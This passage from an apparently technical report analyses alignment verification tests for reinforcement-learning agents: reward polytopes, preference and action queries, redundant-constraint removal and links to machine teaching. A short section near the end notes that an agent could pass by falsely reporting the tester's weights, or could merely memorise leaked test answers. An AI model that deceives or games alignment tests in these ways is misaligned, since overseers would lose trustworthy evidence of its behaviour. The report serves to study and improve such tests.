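The published proof is similar. It first shows that π⋆ is optimal under the agent's reward, which implies that the strict inequalities hold for the agent's optimal values. It then assumes that an agent takes an action the tester considers suboptimal and derives a contradiction.

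### What goes wrong when the tester is indifferent

The lemma also covers testers who have several optimal actions in a state, but the published proof has a gap in that case. The rows compare the tester's optimal actions with suboptimal ones, but never with each other. The agent may therefore strongly prefer one of several actions that are equally good for the tester, and then π⋆ need not be optimal for the agent. The following counterexample is original to this report.

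Suppose a robot can either collect prize A at once or move to a second room and collect prize X or prize Y there. The tester values A at 2 and X and Y at 1 each, so the robot should take A. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 1.8 at the start and the second room is worth 0.81. Since X and Y are worth the same, suppose the tester's optimal policy picks between them at random. The test has a single row, (0.9, −0.405, −0.405).

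An agent that values the prizes at (1, −10, 10) scores 0.9 + 4.05 − 4.05 = 0.9 and passes. But it would go to the second room and take Y, which is worth 8.1 to it, against 0.9 for A, and the tester would lose 0.99. It passes because the row is computed as if the agent chose at random in the second room, so the negative value of X cancels the positive value of Y.

The tester can repair the test by requiring the rows to hold for every deterministic policy that is optimal for the tester. In the example, the policy that takes Y gives the row (0.9, 0, −0.81), on which the agent scores −7.2. To see why this works in general, suppose the agent can choose only among the tester's optimal actions, and let π be the best deterministic policy under the agent's reward. No other tester-optimal action improves on π, and because the rows for π hold, every action that is suboptimal for the tester is strictly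 worse for the agent. So π is optimal for the agent even without the restriction. The disadvantage is that the number of policies to check doubles with each state where two actions tie.

Ties can also make the test fail aligned agents. In another original check, the tester values three immediate outcomes x, y and z at (1, 1, 0), and the agent values them at (1, −1, 0). The agent is aligned because it always chooses x, one of the tester's two favourites. But the test also requires it to prefer y to z, and it scores −1 on that row, (0, 1, −1), so it fails. If the agent's three weights were drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, it would be aligned with probability 2/3 and pass with probability 1/3, so half of aligned agents would fail.

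Choosing different rows would not fix this, because linear inequalities can't exactly describe the set of aligned rewards when the tester has ties. Agents with weights (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) are both aligned, but the midpoint between them is the all-zero reward, which does not guarantee good behavior. Any region defined by linear inequalities that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so a region that includes both agents must also include the zero reward.

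If the tester has one optimal action in every state, the polytope and the aligned reward set are the same. Lemma 1 shows that every reward function in the polytope is aligned. For the converse, suppose R′ is in the aligned reward set. The agent has at least one optimal policy, and all of its optimal policies must be optimal for the tester, so its only optimal policy is π⋆. If some row gave zero or less, another action would be at least as good for the agent as the tester's in some state. The agent would then have an optimal policy that used that action, which contradicts π⋆ being the only one. So every row is positive, and the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

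Ties are common. In an open grid of 10 by 10 cells with the goal in a corner, 81 cells have two first moves that each begin a shortest route to the goal. These ties are harmless if the tied routes have the same feature counts, because any agent whose reward uses the same features is also indifferent between them. Ties cause problems only when the routes have different feature counts that the tester's weights happen to value equally, as with prizes X and Y.

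Even when the tester's reward has no ties, an aligned agent can fail the test because its own reward has them. For example, a robot with weights (1, 0.1, −1) that always goes straight to the goal behaves optimally under the tester's reward, but it fails because its own reward is equally high for some other behavior.

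## How many questions does an exact test need for each kind of query?

The aligned reward polytope determines which reward weights a tester can accept, but the tester still has to find out the agent's weights, or at least which side of each boundary they lie on. Theorem 1 of the ICML paper covers four ways to do this for a rational agent whose reward is linear in the same features as the tester's. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. The last column applies each case to the robot in a white cell beside a goal and a pool of water.

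| What the agent reports | Queries in general | Queries in the white-cell example |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a given state | the rank of the feature matrix, at most k | 3 |
| Its value for a state or an action | at most k(d + 1) | at most 6 |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | depends on the environment | 2 |

These counts measure different things, since a single answer about the weights contains k numbers and a single preference is only one bit.

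### Rewards and values

If the agent reports its weights, the tester multiplies them by the matrix Δ and checks that every result is positive. Brown and colleagues consider this case mainly of theoretical interest, but they solve the next two cases by reducing them to it.

Suppose the agent only reports its reward in states that the tester names. Each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. The feature matrix has one row for each state, and its rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others. If the tester chooses the states well, as many answers as the rank are enough to test the agent. For a grid of 100 cells in three colours, the matrix has 100 rows but a rank of 3, so the tester asks about one cell of each colour. In the white-cell example, the tester asks about the goal, the white cell and the water. If the robot answers 1, 0.05 and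 −1, the tester knows all its weights and can pass it.

The rank is lower than k when some features always occur together. If every depot has a lamp and no other cell does, the tester can learn only the sum of the depot and lamp weights from the answers. That is enough, because only the sum affects the agent's reward in this environment. If the answers are noisy, Brown and colleagues suggest estimating the weights by linear regression, but the verdict may then be wrong, especially for an agent close to a boundary.

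An agent that reports values gives away its rewards indirectly. Write V′ and Q′ for its optimal values under its own reward R′. Then

R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[V′(s′)].

To find the reward in one state, the tester asks for the value of one action there and the value of each state that action can lead to. An action can lead to at most d states, so finding the reward in k states takes at most k(d + 1) queries. In the white-cell example, every action can lead to only one state, so the limit is 3 × 2 = 6 queries.

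Three questions are enough because their answers overlap. Suppose the robot values the goal at 1, going to the goal from the white cell at 0.95, and going there from the water at −0.1. Its reward is then 0.95 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.05 for the white cell and −0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1 for the water.

The tester could also skip the rewards and compare the action values directly. This robot values going at 0.95, staying at 0.905 and stepping into the water at −0.04, so it will go. A rational agent is aligned if, in every state, each action it values most is also optimal for the tester. This check, which is not in the paper, doesn't require shared features and avoids the previous section's problems with ties. But it needs many more queries. A grid of 100 cells with four actions in each has 400 action values, whereas the reward-based test needs at most six values if there are three features and every move has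 only one possible result.

### Preferences over trajectories

When the agent prefers trajectory B to trajectory A, the tester learns that

w′·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0,

where Φ lists the discounted features along a trajectory. Each answer therefore places the agent's weights in a half-space. The tester never learns the weights themselves, so the test proves alignment only if every set of weights that would give all the right answers lies in the aligned reward set.

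In the white cell, the tester asks whether the robot prefers to go to the goal at once or wait one step first, and whether it prefers to go directly or through the water. The right answers give the two rows of Δ, (0.09, −0.9, 0) and (0.09, 0, −0.9). One query could not be enough, because a half-space doesn't fit inside the wedge where two different half-spaces overlap. The robot must also be allowed to answer that it has no preference. Otherwise a robot with weights (1, 0.1, −1), which is indifferent between going and waiting, could give the right answer by chance.

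Theorem 1 gives no formula for the number of preference queries, and that number has no general limit in terms of k. With two features, the aligned region is a wedge with at most two edges, so two queries are enough. With three features, it is a cone, which can have any number of flat sides. For example, if a state has one good action and n bad ones whose feature vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, the tester may need n queries to pass every aligned agent and no others.

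Randomness in the environment causes a more serious problem. The rows of Δ contain expected feature counts, which average over everything that might happen after an action, but a trajectory shows only one outcome. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a single trajectory generally won't match the expected counts, but argue that the tester can make up for this by constructing more trajectories, until the test's region approaches a subset of the polytope.

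An original counterexample shows that this can fail if the tester may ask only about trajectories that could occur. A robot can take a safe road or a shortcut. The shortcut gets it there quickly nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash. The tester values a quick arrival at 10, a safe one at 8 and a crash at −20. The shortcut is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, so the robot should take the safe road. But if the robot's own reward for a crash is only −1 and its other two rewards match the tester's, it values the shortcut at 8.9 on average and takes it.

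Yet the robot ranks every pair of possible trajectories as the tester does, because both put a quick arrival above a safe one and a safe one above a crash. No list of such queries can expose it. The tester would have to offer a gamble, such as a choice between a safe arrival and a 90% chance of a quick one with a 10% chance of a crash. Sequences that could never happen, such as several arrivals and a crash in a row, might also reveal how heavily the robot weighs a crash. The problem doesn't arise in the grids that Brown and colleagues tested, where every move has only one possible result.

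### Removing redundant questions

Many rows of Δ add nothing to the test. Suppose the tester in the white-cell example adds a third question, asking whether the robot would rather go straight to the goal or wait one step and then go through the water. Subtracting the feature counts gives the row (0.171, −0.9, −0.81). This is the first row plus 0.9 times the second, so any robot that answers the first two questions correctly must also answer the third correctly.

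With hundreds of rows, the tester can find such cases by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Paulraj and Sumathi (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Redundant Constraints Identification Methods in Linear Programming Problems*, compare several methods for the task. The one that Brown and colleagues use checks each row in turn:

1. Set the row aside and keep the others as constraints.
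2. Find the smallest result that the row can give for any weights that satisfy those constraints.
3. If that result is zero or more, the other rows already imply this one, so delete it. If it is negative, put the row back.

For the third question, with weights (g, h, k) for goal, white and water, the program minimises 0.171g − 0.9h − 0.81k subject to 0.09g − 0.9h ≥ 0 and 0.09g − 0.9k ≥ 0. The minimum is 0, so the tester deletes the question. For the first question, the program minimises 0.09g − 0.9h subject only to the second constraint. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the minimum is −0.99, for a robot with weights (−1, 1, −1). The tester keeps the question because this robot would pass without it.

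The tester has to delete rows one at a time. If two rows are identical, each makes the other redundant, and deleting both at once would remove a constraint the test needs.

Before this step, Brown and colleagues also delete near-duplicate rows, whose directions have a cosine distance below 0.0001 (an angle of about 0.8 degrees). Up to 0.23% of all possible weight directions satisfy one of two such rows but not the other, so their "exact" test could in principle pass a few misaligned agents. The 0.23% figure is this report's own calculation, and none of their reported experiments shows such an error.

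### Two questions on an island

Brown and colleagues demonstrate the preference test on an island gridworld adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments for studying safety problems. In the original, a robot has to reach a goal under the side constraint of not touching the water, and it receives its distance from the nearest water cell as extra information. Brown and colleagues instead make avoiding the water part of the reward, with the same tester's weights as in the white-cell example.

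Removing the redundant rows leaves two preference queries. The first checks that the robot prefers moving to the goal over visiting more white cells. A robot that valued white cells enough to stay on the island would fail it. The second checks that the robot prefers white cells to water cells, which catches a robot that doesn't mind entering water. The two correct answers together imply all the other rows, so a rational robot that gives both will act optimally from every cell on the island.

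A second gridworld, with lava in place of water, also needs two queries. In one of them, the trajectory that the robot should prefer starts in the lava and bumps into the edge of the grid before leaving the lava, although leaving at once would have been better. A preference query can therefore use trajectories that no sensible agent would follow.

In a larger experiment with randomly generated grids and agents, the weight test and the preference test both caught every misaligned agent. But the reported accuracy is one minus the false positive rate, so it doesn't measure how many aligned agents would fail the tests.

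### Would a few random questions do?

Brown and colleagues also claim that a logarithmic number of preferences over randomly generated trajectories is enough to represent the aligned reward polytope accurately. If so, the tester wouldn't need to choose the questions carefully. They cite *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), a study of how rankings of demonstrations help a machine learn a reward function.

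The proof in that paper starts with a finite number J₀ of wrong reward functions, each of which some comparison of trajectories would rule out. It treats each random half-space as eliminating half of those that remain. After n half-spaces, J₀/2ⁿ are left, so reducing them to a number J takes

n = log₂(J₀/J).

Ten random comparisons would eliminate 99.9% of the wrong reward functions, and twenty would eliminate all but about one in a million.

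The halving depends on the assumption that every wrong reward function is equally easy to eliminate. This is plausible for the first comparison but not for later ones, because the surviving reward functions tend to be close to the true one. If the half-spaces have uniformly random directions, a comparison eliminates weights θ degrees from the true weights with probability θ/180, which is one half at 90 degrees but only 5% at 9 degrees.

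With two features, n comparisons leave 1/(n + 1) of all weight directions on average. Ten comparisons therefore leave about 9% rather than 0.1%, and reaching 0.1% takes 999 comparisons. With three features, ten comparisons leave about 3.5%. These are original calculations, but they agree with established results in learning theory.

*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) studies the same geometry, in which a learner has to find an unknown half-space through the origin from labelled examples. The number of examples needed to bring the error rate down to η grows in proportion to 1/η if the examples are random, but roughly in proportion to log(1/η) if the learner chooses well which ones to have labelled.

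Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, find a similar difference when the goal is to rank n objects described by a few known features. Choosing each question based on earlier answers can identify the ranking with a number of comparisons that grows with log n on average, but random questions have to cover almost every pair. For 100 objects and three features, their bound implies that random questions need to cover at least about 3,900 of the 4,950 pairs for an even chance of success. An alignment tester doesn't need the full ranking and already knows the right answers, so they can choose in advance the few comparisons that matter.

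Even if the remaining volume did shrink exponentially, a small volume would not prove alignment. The remaining region always contains the tester's weights, but if these lie close to the boundary of the aligned set, even a small region can extend outside that set. In the white-cell example, the tester's weights (50, −1, −50) are less than 5 degrees from the boundary, and a robot with weights (49, 5, −50) is just outside it. This robot values a white cell at more than a tenth of the goal, so it stays there forever, and the tester loses 54 points. A random half-space has only a 2.7% chance of exposing the robot, which would pass ten random questions about 76% of the time and a hundred about 6% of the time.

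Brown and Niekum had made a related criticism of an earlier teaching method, which added demonstrations until the volume of possible rewards fell below a threshold. They pointed out that a small volume doesn't bound the learner's loss, and that the volume can be zero while many rewards remain possible. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in one state, the learner infers that both have the same value. With three features, this can confine the weights to a plane, which has no volume but contains infinitely many different rewards.

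Aligned agents can also fail random questions. These questions often compare two bad trajectories, which an aligned agent may rank differently from the tester, as the delivery robot with weights −1 and 10 did. Brown and colleagues had this problem when they generated random questions for a test based on estimated human preferences. Their larger tests became so strict that almost no reward function passed.

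A tester who wants to know how good a reward function is, rather than whether to pass an agent, may prefer a graded measure. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) notes that Brown and colleagues define alignment in terms of optimal policies, and proposes a real-valued alignment score instead.

### What all four cases take for granted

Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. Suppose that, in a grid of three colours, the agent also gets a large reward in one white cell, perhaps because it has a charger. The tester asks about one cell of each colour and solves three equations for three weights. If none of those cells has the charger, the weights fit all three answers perfectly and the tester has no sign that a feature is missing. A fourth answer could reveal the problem only if it came from the cell with the charger.

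The agent must also answer truthfully. An agent that knows the tester's weights can repeat them even if its own are different. Even without knowing them, an agent that answers at random passes a test of two preference queries one time in four.

Finally, the answers must come from the reward that drives the agent's behaviour. A robot might pass the test by accurately reporting the reward function its engineers used in training, yet behave badly because its policy never became optimal for that reward. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes finite behavioural tests as filters that provide no information about behaviour outside the domain they evaluate. A tester can draw conclusions about the rest of the agent's behaviour only by assuming that the same reward function produces both the answers and the actions.

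Making the test as short as possible also makes these assumptions harder to check. Linear programming removes the questions whose answers the tester can already predict. If the robot in the white cell answered the first two questions correctly and the third wrongly, no linear reward on the shared features could explain its answers. The tester would then know that at least one assumption was false, but the shortest test leaves out the third question.

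## How is testing a reward related to teaching one?

Designing a short alignment test is almost the same problem as teaching a task with as few examples as possible. The tester and the teacher both already know the right answers and have to choose the few questions or examples that matter. Machine teaching studies how to find the smallest training set from which a given learner will recover a given target. Brown and Niekum worked on teaching rewards before testing them, and one of the action tests in the ICML paper comes from their teaching algorithm.

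### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, set out the standard definitions, and a journal version followed in 1995. In their model, a concept labels every instance as positive or negative, and the learner knows which class of concepts the target belongs to. A teaching set for a concept c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of examples that its hardest concept needs:

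TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

Suppose a robot recharges whenever its battery is below some whole-number percentage, and the right threshold is 20. A teacher needs two examples, "recharge at 19" and "carry on at 20", because no other threshold fits both. A learner who chose which levels to ask about could halve the range with each question and would need about seven. A learner shown random levels would need about 150, on average, to see both 19 and 20. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, makes the same comparison for thresholds on a continuous line. The learner's error shrinks roughly as 1/n with n random examples and as 1/2ⁿ with n well-chosen questions, while a teacher needs only two examples.

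The same two battery levels also make a test. If a robot has a threshold and answers correctly at 19 and 20, its threshold must be 20. Goldman and Kearns noticed the similarity between teaching and Romanik and Smith's work on testing geometric objects, where a set of test points has to show whether an object matches a target. Both pairs independently found that six points are enough for a rectangle on a grid: two opposite corners, which should be inside, and one point just beyond each side. Romanik (1992), in *Approximate Testing and Learnability*, relaxed the problem so that the examples only have to separate the target from concepts that differ from it by more than a given error. This loosely resembles allowing an agent a loss of ε.

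Some classes take many examples to teach. One such class has 101 possible agents acting in 100 states. One agent acts correctly everywhere, and each of the other 100 makes a mistake in a different state. Each example of correct behaviour rules out only one faulty agent, so teaching the flawless policy takes 100 examples. Teaching a faulty policy takes only one, from the state where that agent makes its mistake. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be as high as the number of concepts minus one. For the same reason, a tester who assumes nothing about the agent has to ask about every state.

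### When a test and a lesson need the same questions

The following argument is original, although Brown and colleagues make the comparison informally when they call alignment verification a form of "machine testing". Let Q be a set of questions whose answers depend only on the agent's reward, such as preference queries that allow "no preference" as an answer. Let V(Q) be the set of rewards, among those the tester considers possible, that give the right answer to every question in Q.

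1. Suppose V(Q) lies inside the aligned reward set. A rational agent that passes the test has a reward in V(Q), so it is aligned. Now give the questions and the right answers to a learner that adopts any reward consistent with them and then acts rationally. It also ends up with a reward in V(Q), so it is aligned too.

2. Suppose V(Q) contains a reward outside the aligned reward set. Some policy is optimal under this reward but misaligned by the tester's standard. An agent with this reward and this policy would pass the test. A learner could adopt the same reward and the same policy, so the lesson would fail as well.

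Passing the test therefore guarantees that an agent is aligned exactly when the answers would teach any learner consistent with them to behave as the tester wants. In the white-cell example, the answers to the two preference queries would be enough. A learner that knew both might settle on weights of (1, 0.05, −1) rather than the tester's, but it would still go straight to the goal.

However, this condition only rules out false positives. If V(Q) is much smaller than the aligned reward set, aligned agents with rewards outside V(Q) will fail the test. This isn't a problem for teaching, because the learner needs only one good reward.

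With three features, an exact preference test may need a hundred queries, one for each flat side of the aligned reward polytope. A teacher needs only three comparisons, if suitable trajectories exist, because three half-spaces can enclose a narrow cone around the teacher's weights. If those three comparisons were used as a test, no misaligned agent would pass, but most aligned agents would fail.

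### What changes when the tester keeps the answers

Teaching and testing both use examples, but a teacher supplies the answers and a tester asks the agent for them. Keeping the answers secret hides only one bit per preference query, because anyone who knows how the tester built the test can work out from each query where one boundary of the acceptable region lies, and only has to guess which side is right. If the answers leak and a developer trains an agent on them, the agent may adopt a reward that fits them and become aligned, or it may only memorise them, and the test can no longer distinguish the two cases.

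A tester also needs to learn only whether the agent is aligned, so they can stop at the first wrong answer without finding out what reward a failing agent has. Because they test for a single target reward, the length of the test depends on how many examples it takes to teach that reward, which may be far below the teaching dimension of the class.

Testing and teaching also differ in how they handle ties. When a teacher demonstrates an action, a learner who infers rewards concludes only that the action is at least as good as the alternatives. After watching a robot go from the white cell to the goal, the learner might adopt the boundary weights (1, 0.1, −1), which make it indifferent between going and staying, and then stay forever. The preference test excludes such weights.

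The equivalence between testing and teaching is not exact for action queries. If a deterministic agent with weights (1, 0.1, −1) answers that it would go to the goal, it will do so whenever it is in that cell. The tester therefore knows how the agent breaks the tie there, while a learner may break it the other way. Questions that would fail as a lesson may still work as a test, if the only ties they leave open are in the queried states.

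Finally, a teacher can sometimes rely on how the learner interprets the choice of examples. Goldman and Kearns rule this out by requiring a teaching set to work for every consistent learner. Without this requirement, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the first example stands for the first concept, the second for the second, and so on. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching based Parameters*, note that some recent papers describe the requirement as unnatural in certain applications.

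They compare several measures of teaching difficulty, including one that never exceeds the VC dimension, the largest number of instances that a class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of the 101 agents above is 1, because an agent can be right or wrong in any single state but no agent is wrong in two. Under that measure, the lesson would need at most one example instead of 100.

A learner could reason that if the target had a fault, a helpful teacher would have shown it. A tester can't reason this way because they don't know where the agent's faults are. If they haven't asked about a state, that is no evidence that the agent behaves well there.

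Brown and Niekum built a learner that applies this reasoning to rewards. It favors reward functions under which the demonstrations are informative as well as optimal. In a simulated task of moving a ball into one of four bins, with 50 randomly generated rewards, it needed fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. That saving comes from assuming that the teacher chose informative demonstrations, so it doesn't shorten an alignment test.

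### Teaching a reward by set cover

A teacher who can only demonstrate optimal actions can't use the shortcut of enclosing a narrow cone. Every reward in the consistent reward set of the teacher's policy makes all the demonstrated actions optimal, so the demonstrations can rule out, at most, the rewards outside that set.

Cakmak and Lopes proposed a method for choosing such demonstrations in 2012. As Brown and Niekum describe it, the method draws random weight vectors, calculates the share that fit the demonstrations so far, and adds whichever demonstration reduces this share the most. This is the volume-based method they criticised for not bounding the learner's loss. Also, once the remaining region is so small that none of the random vectors falls inside it, the estimated volume is zero and the method can't determine whether another demonstration would help.

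Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, doesn't estimate volumes. It treats each half-space that bounds the consistent reward set as an item to cover, and each demonstration as a set of items:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and the feature counts μ(s, a) of every action in every state.
2. List the half-spaces that define the consistent reward set, and remove duplicates and redundant ones by linear programming.
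3. From each possible starting state, generate a demonstration by following the optimal policy for a fixed number of steps. If the policy is random, generate several.
4. For each demonstration, work out which half-spaces it reveals by comparing the action taken in each state with every alternative.
5. Choose the demonstration that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

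In the grid of six cells, where the robot should go round the grey cell, the reward weights w₀ for white and w₁ for grey must satisfy two half-space constraints, w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. A demonstration that starts in the bottom middle cell covers the first constraint but gives only a weaker version of the second, w₁ ≤ w₀. A learner could therefore set both weights to −1 and cut across the grey cell when starting from the top right. A demonstration from the top right covers both constraints, so the algorithm chooses it and stops.

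As printed, the algorithm would run forever if some half-space came only from a state that no candidate demonstration visited, although Brown and Niekum claim that it always terminates. Their experiments avoid this problem by letting demonstrations start anywhere, and a tester can avoid it by asking about any state.

They also state that the algorithm is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the best possible lesson, provided the learner treats the demonstrations as free of error. The number 1 − 1/e is about 63%, but it belongs to a different problem. If a teacher may give only n demonstrations, then choosing greedily, as in step 5, covers at least 63% as many half-spaces as the best n demonstrations could. This doesn't limit how many demonstrations it takes to cover all of them. For that, Goldman and Kearns cite a proof by Chvátal that the greedy method comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest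 number. The factor is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

where m is the largest number of half-spaces that one demonstration covers.

For example, suppose two demonstrations could together cover 30 half-spaces, 15 each. Four other demonstrations cover separate groups of 16, 8, 4 and 2 of these half-spaces, and each of the first two demonstrations covers half of every group. The greedy method picks the demonstration that covers 16 first, then those that cover 8, 4 and 2. It uses four demonstrations when two would be enough, which is more than a 63% guarantee on the number of demonstrations would allow.

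### How well it taught

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 9 by 9 cells with eight features. Each demonstration showed a single action. They gave each method's demonstrations to a learner, which inferred a reward function and computed a policy from it.

| Method | Demonstrations | States with a wrong action | Average policy loss | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 |
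| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| Random demonstrations | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |
| Set Cover Optimal Teaching | 17.16 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 |
| The same, keeping redundant half-spaces | 66.74 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 |

The volume method stopped too early even after nearly three hours of computation. Set Cover Optimal Teaching needed demonstrations in about a fifth of the 81 cells, and removing redundant half-spaces cut the number by almost three quarters with hardly any effect on the result.

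The random demonstrations are the most instructive comparison for a tester because they gave an average loss of only 0.015, yet the learner still chose wrongly in about eight of the 81 cells. Choosing the demonstrations carefully made little difference to the average loss but a large difference to whether the policy was right in every state, which exact alignment requires.

Brown and Niekum also use the algorithm to judge learners that choose their own questions. A teacher who knows the target should need no more examples than a learner who has to search for it, so the number the teacher needs serves as a benchmark. On 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the state with the largest plausible loss came close to this benchmark, while one that asked about the state where it was least sure of the right action ended up doing no better than one that asked at random. They call the benchmark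 an approximate lower bound. It is only approximate because the algorithm chooses examples greedily, which can make the lesson longer than the shortest one possible.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Goldman and Kearns proved that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item in a list. In teaching, the items are the wrong concepts, and each example corresponds to the set of concepts it rules out. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Servedio later proved an NP-hardness result for a natural class of concepts, the intersections of two half-spaces, in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (2001).

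Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, found the same difficulty for a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward. The learner gives each action in each state a score, w·φ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest score. A demonstration of action a in state s tells it that

w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b.

The inequalities are strict, so this learner doesn't have the problem with ties that a reward learner has.

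Their condition for successful teaching uses the cone formed by all positive combinations of the difference vectors φ(s, a) − φ(s, b). The cone's extreme rays are its edge directions, which no combination of other directions in the cone can produce. A set of demonstrations teaches the whole policy if and only if it includes a difference vector on every extreme ray. Any other difference vector is a positive combination of those on the extreme rays, so its inequality follows from theirs. But if the teacher leaves out an extreme ray, some weights satisfy all the other inequalities and violate the one for that ray.

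In the white-cell test, the two rows of Δ lie on the two extreme rays, and the redundant third question lies between them.

Bharti and colleagues illustrate the condition with a game in which a player sees six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges and, in case of a tie, the one furthest to the right. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards. If the learner scores each slot by its position and its number of edges, two boards are enough to teach the rule:

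- On the first, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. Picking slot 1 shows that one extra edge outweighs five places to the right.
- On the second, two diamonds tie for the most edges. Picking the one on the right shows that position to the right has a positive weight.

Together these two facts determine the right choice on every board. They would also work as a two-question test for any agent known to score the slots this way.

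The smallest lesson is easy to find with two features, but with three, the cone can have any number of extreme rays, and one state may cover several. Bharti and colleagues show how to turn any set cover problem into a teaching problem with three features. They create a state for each set and an extreme ray for each item, with the rays arranged around a circle. A fast method for finding the smallest lesson would also solve set cover quickly, so the teaching problem is NP-hard.

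Their algorithm finds the extreme rays quickly by linear programming, then chooses states greedily. They state that the lesson is at most log(|A| − 1) times as long as the shortest, where |A| is the number of actions. This can't be quite right, since it would give a lesson of length zero when there are two actions. One state can cover at most |A| − 1 extreme rays, so the standard bound for greedy set cover is a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(|A| − 1). This factor is 1 with two actions, which makes the greedy lesson the shortest possible, and about 1.83 with four actions, as on a grid.

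In experiments, the greedy version always found the shortest lesson for a family of problems called polygon towers, but it can't go wrong on these problems. Every state in the shortest lesson covers some extreme ray that no other state covers, and for each remaining state, some state in the lesson covers all the same rays. The experiments therefore don't show how the greedy version would do on harder problems.

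### Which teaching results a tester can use

The hardness result depends on the type of query. If suitable trajectories exist, an exact preference test needs one query for each non-redundant half-space, so the tester doesn't have to solve a set cover problem.

An answer to an action query covers several half-spaces at once, because it compares the chosen action with every alternative. Finding the shortest action test is therefore NP-hard in general. To see this, suppose that every action immediately ends the task in a cell with its own features. A rational agent then picks the outcome with the highest w·φ, just as the behaviour-cloning learner picks the action with the highest score. If the agent's weights never leave it indifferent, certifying it takes exactly the states that would teach the learner. This hardness matters little to a tester, because a greedy test covers the same half-spaces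 and is only somewhat longer than necessary. With four actions and one state per query, it is at most 1.83 times as long as the shortest test.

The experimental results carry over less well to testing. Brown and Niekum measured how a learner acted after it inferred the most likely reward from demonstrations. A test has to account for every agent that could give the same answers, including those whose rewards are barely consistent with them. The learner chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states, but that figure doesn't indicate the false positive rate, which is the share of misaligned agents that would pass a test in the same 17 states.

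Teaching and testing also differ in how they count a demonstration. A teacher can count a demonstration of 20 steps as one example, since the learner only watches it. When Brown and colleagues turned the algorithm into an action test, they asked the agent for its action in each state along the demonstration, so the same 20 steps became 20 questions. An algorithm that minimises the number of demonstrations can still include steps that reveal nothing new, and each of those steps adds a question to the test.

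## How are tests built when the agent only answers with actions?

Brown and colleagues describe three heuristics for choosing the states in which to ask a black-box agent what it would do. In all three, the tester knows their own reward and the environment, so they can work out the optimal actions beforehand. The agent passes if it gives an optimal action in every queried state.

An exactly aligned agent takes only optimal actions, so it passes any test of this kind as long as the tester accepts every optimal action when several tie. Such tests then differ only in their length and in how many misaligned agents pass. If the tester accepts only one of two tied actions, an aligned agent that breaks ties at random has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten such questions in a row.

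The worked examples and arguments below are original, and their agents are deterministic except where stated.

### Critical states

The first heuristic selects the decisions with the most at stake. Brown and colleagues adapted it from Huang and colleagues (2018), who used critical states to help people judge how far to trust a robot. A state s is critical if its best action beats the average action by more than a threshold t:

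max Q⋆(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q⋆(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of actions available and the sum runs over all of them. The left side is the average of the gaps g(s, a). It measures what the tester would expect to lose if the agent took one action at random and then behaved optimally.

At the gate, the delivery robot gives up no reward by taking the path, 0.729 by waiting and 0.99 by cutting across. The gate's score is the average of these, 0.573. The flowerbed scores 1.35 because the robot has only two actions there: moving on, which gives up nothing, and waiting, which gives up 2.7. The two path cells score 0.405 and 0.45.

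With a threshold of 1, the tester asks only about the flowerbed. Every rational robot that dislikes flowerbeds and likes the depot would leave the flowerbed at once, including the robots that should never have entered it. These robots differ at the gate, but the choice of action matters less there, so the test leaves it out. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds a question about the gate and keeps the one about the flowerbed. Brown and colleagues point out that critical states are often redundant, because different states tend to matter for similar reasons.

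The effect of the threshold also depends on the scale of the reward. At t = 0.2, the value Brown and colleagues used in their experiments, all four cells of the garden are critical under the weights −2 and 10. If the tester divides those weights by 12, the highest score falls to about 0.11, so no cell is critical. The test is then empty, and every robot passes it.

Averaging can hide a dangerous action among harmless ones. If one action in four loses 0.7 and the others lose nothing, the state's average score is 0.175, so the tester skips it.

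Still, a critical-state test can guarantee something about every deterministic agent, rational or not. In a state that isn't critical, the gaps add up to at most |A|t, so no single action gives up more than that. By the performance difference identity, an agent that answers correctly in every critical state loses at most

|A|t/(1 − γ)

from any state. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and t = 0.2, the limit is 8. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the tester has to lower t to 0.025. The test is then short only if most states have almost nothing at stake.

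### Demonstrations with the actions hidden

The second heuristic uses the demonstrations that Set Cover Optimal Teaching picks for the tester's reward. The tester hides the actions in these demonstrations and asks the agent what it would do in each state.

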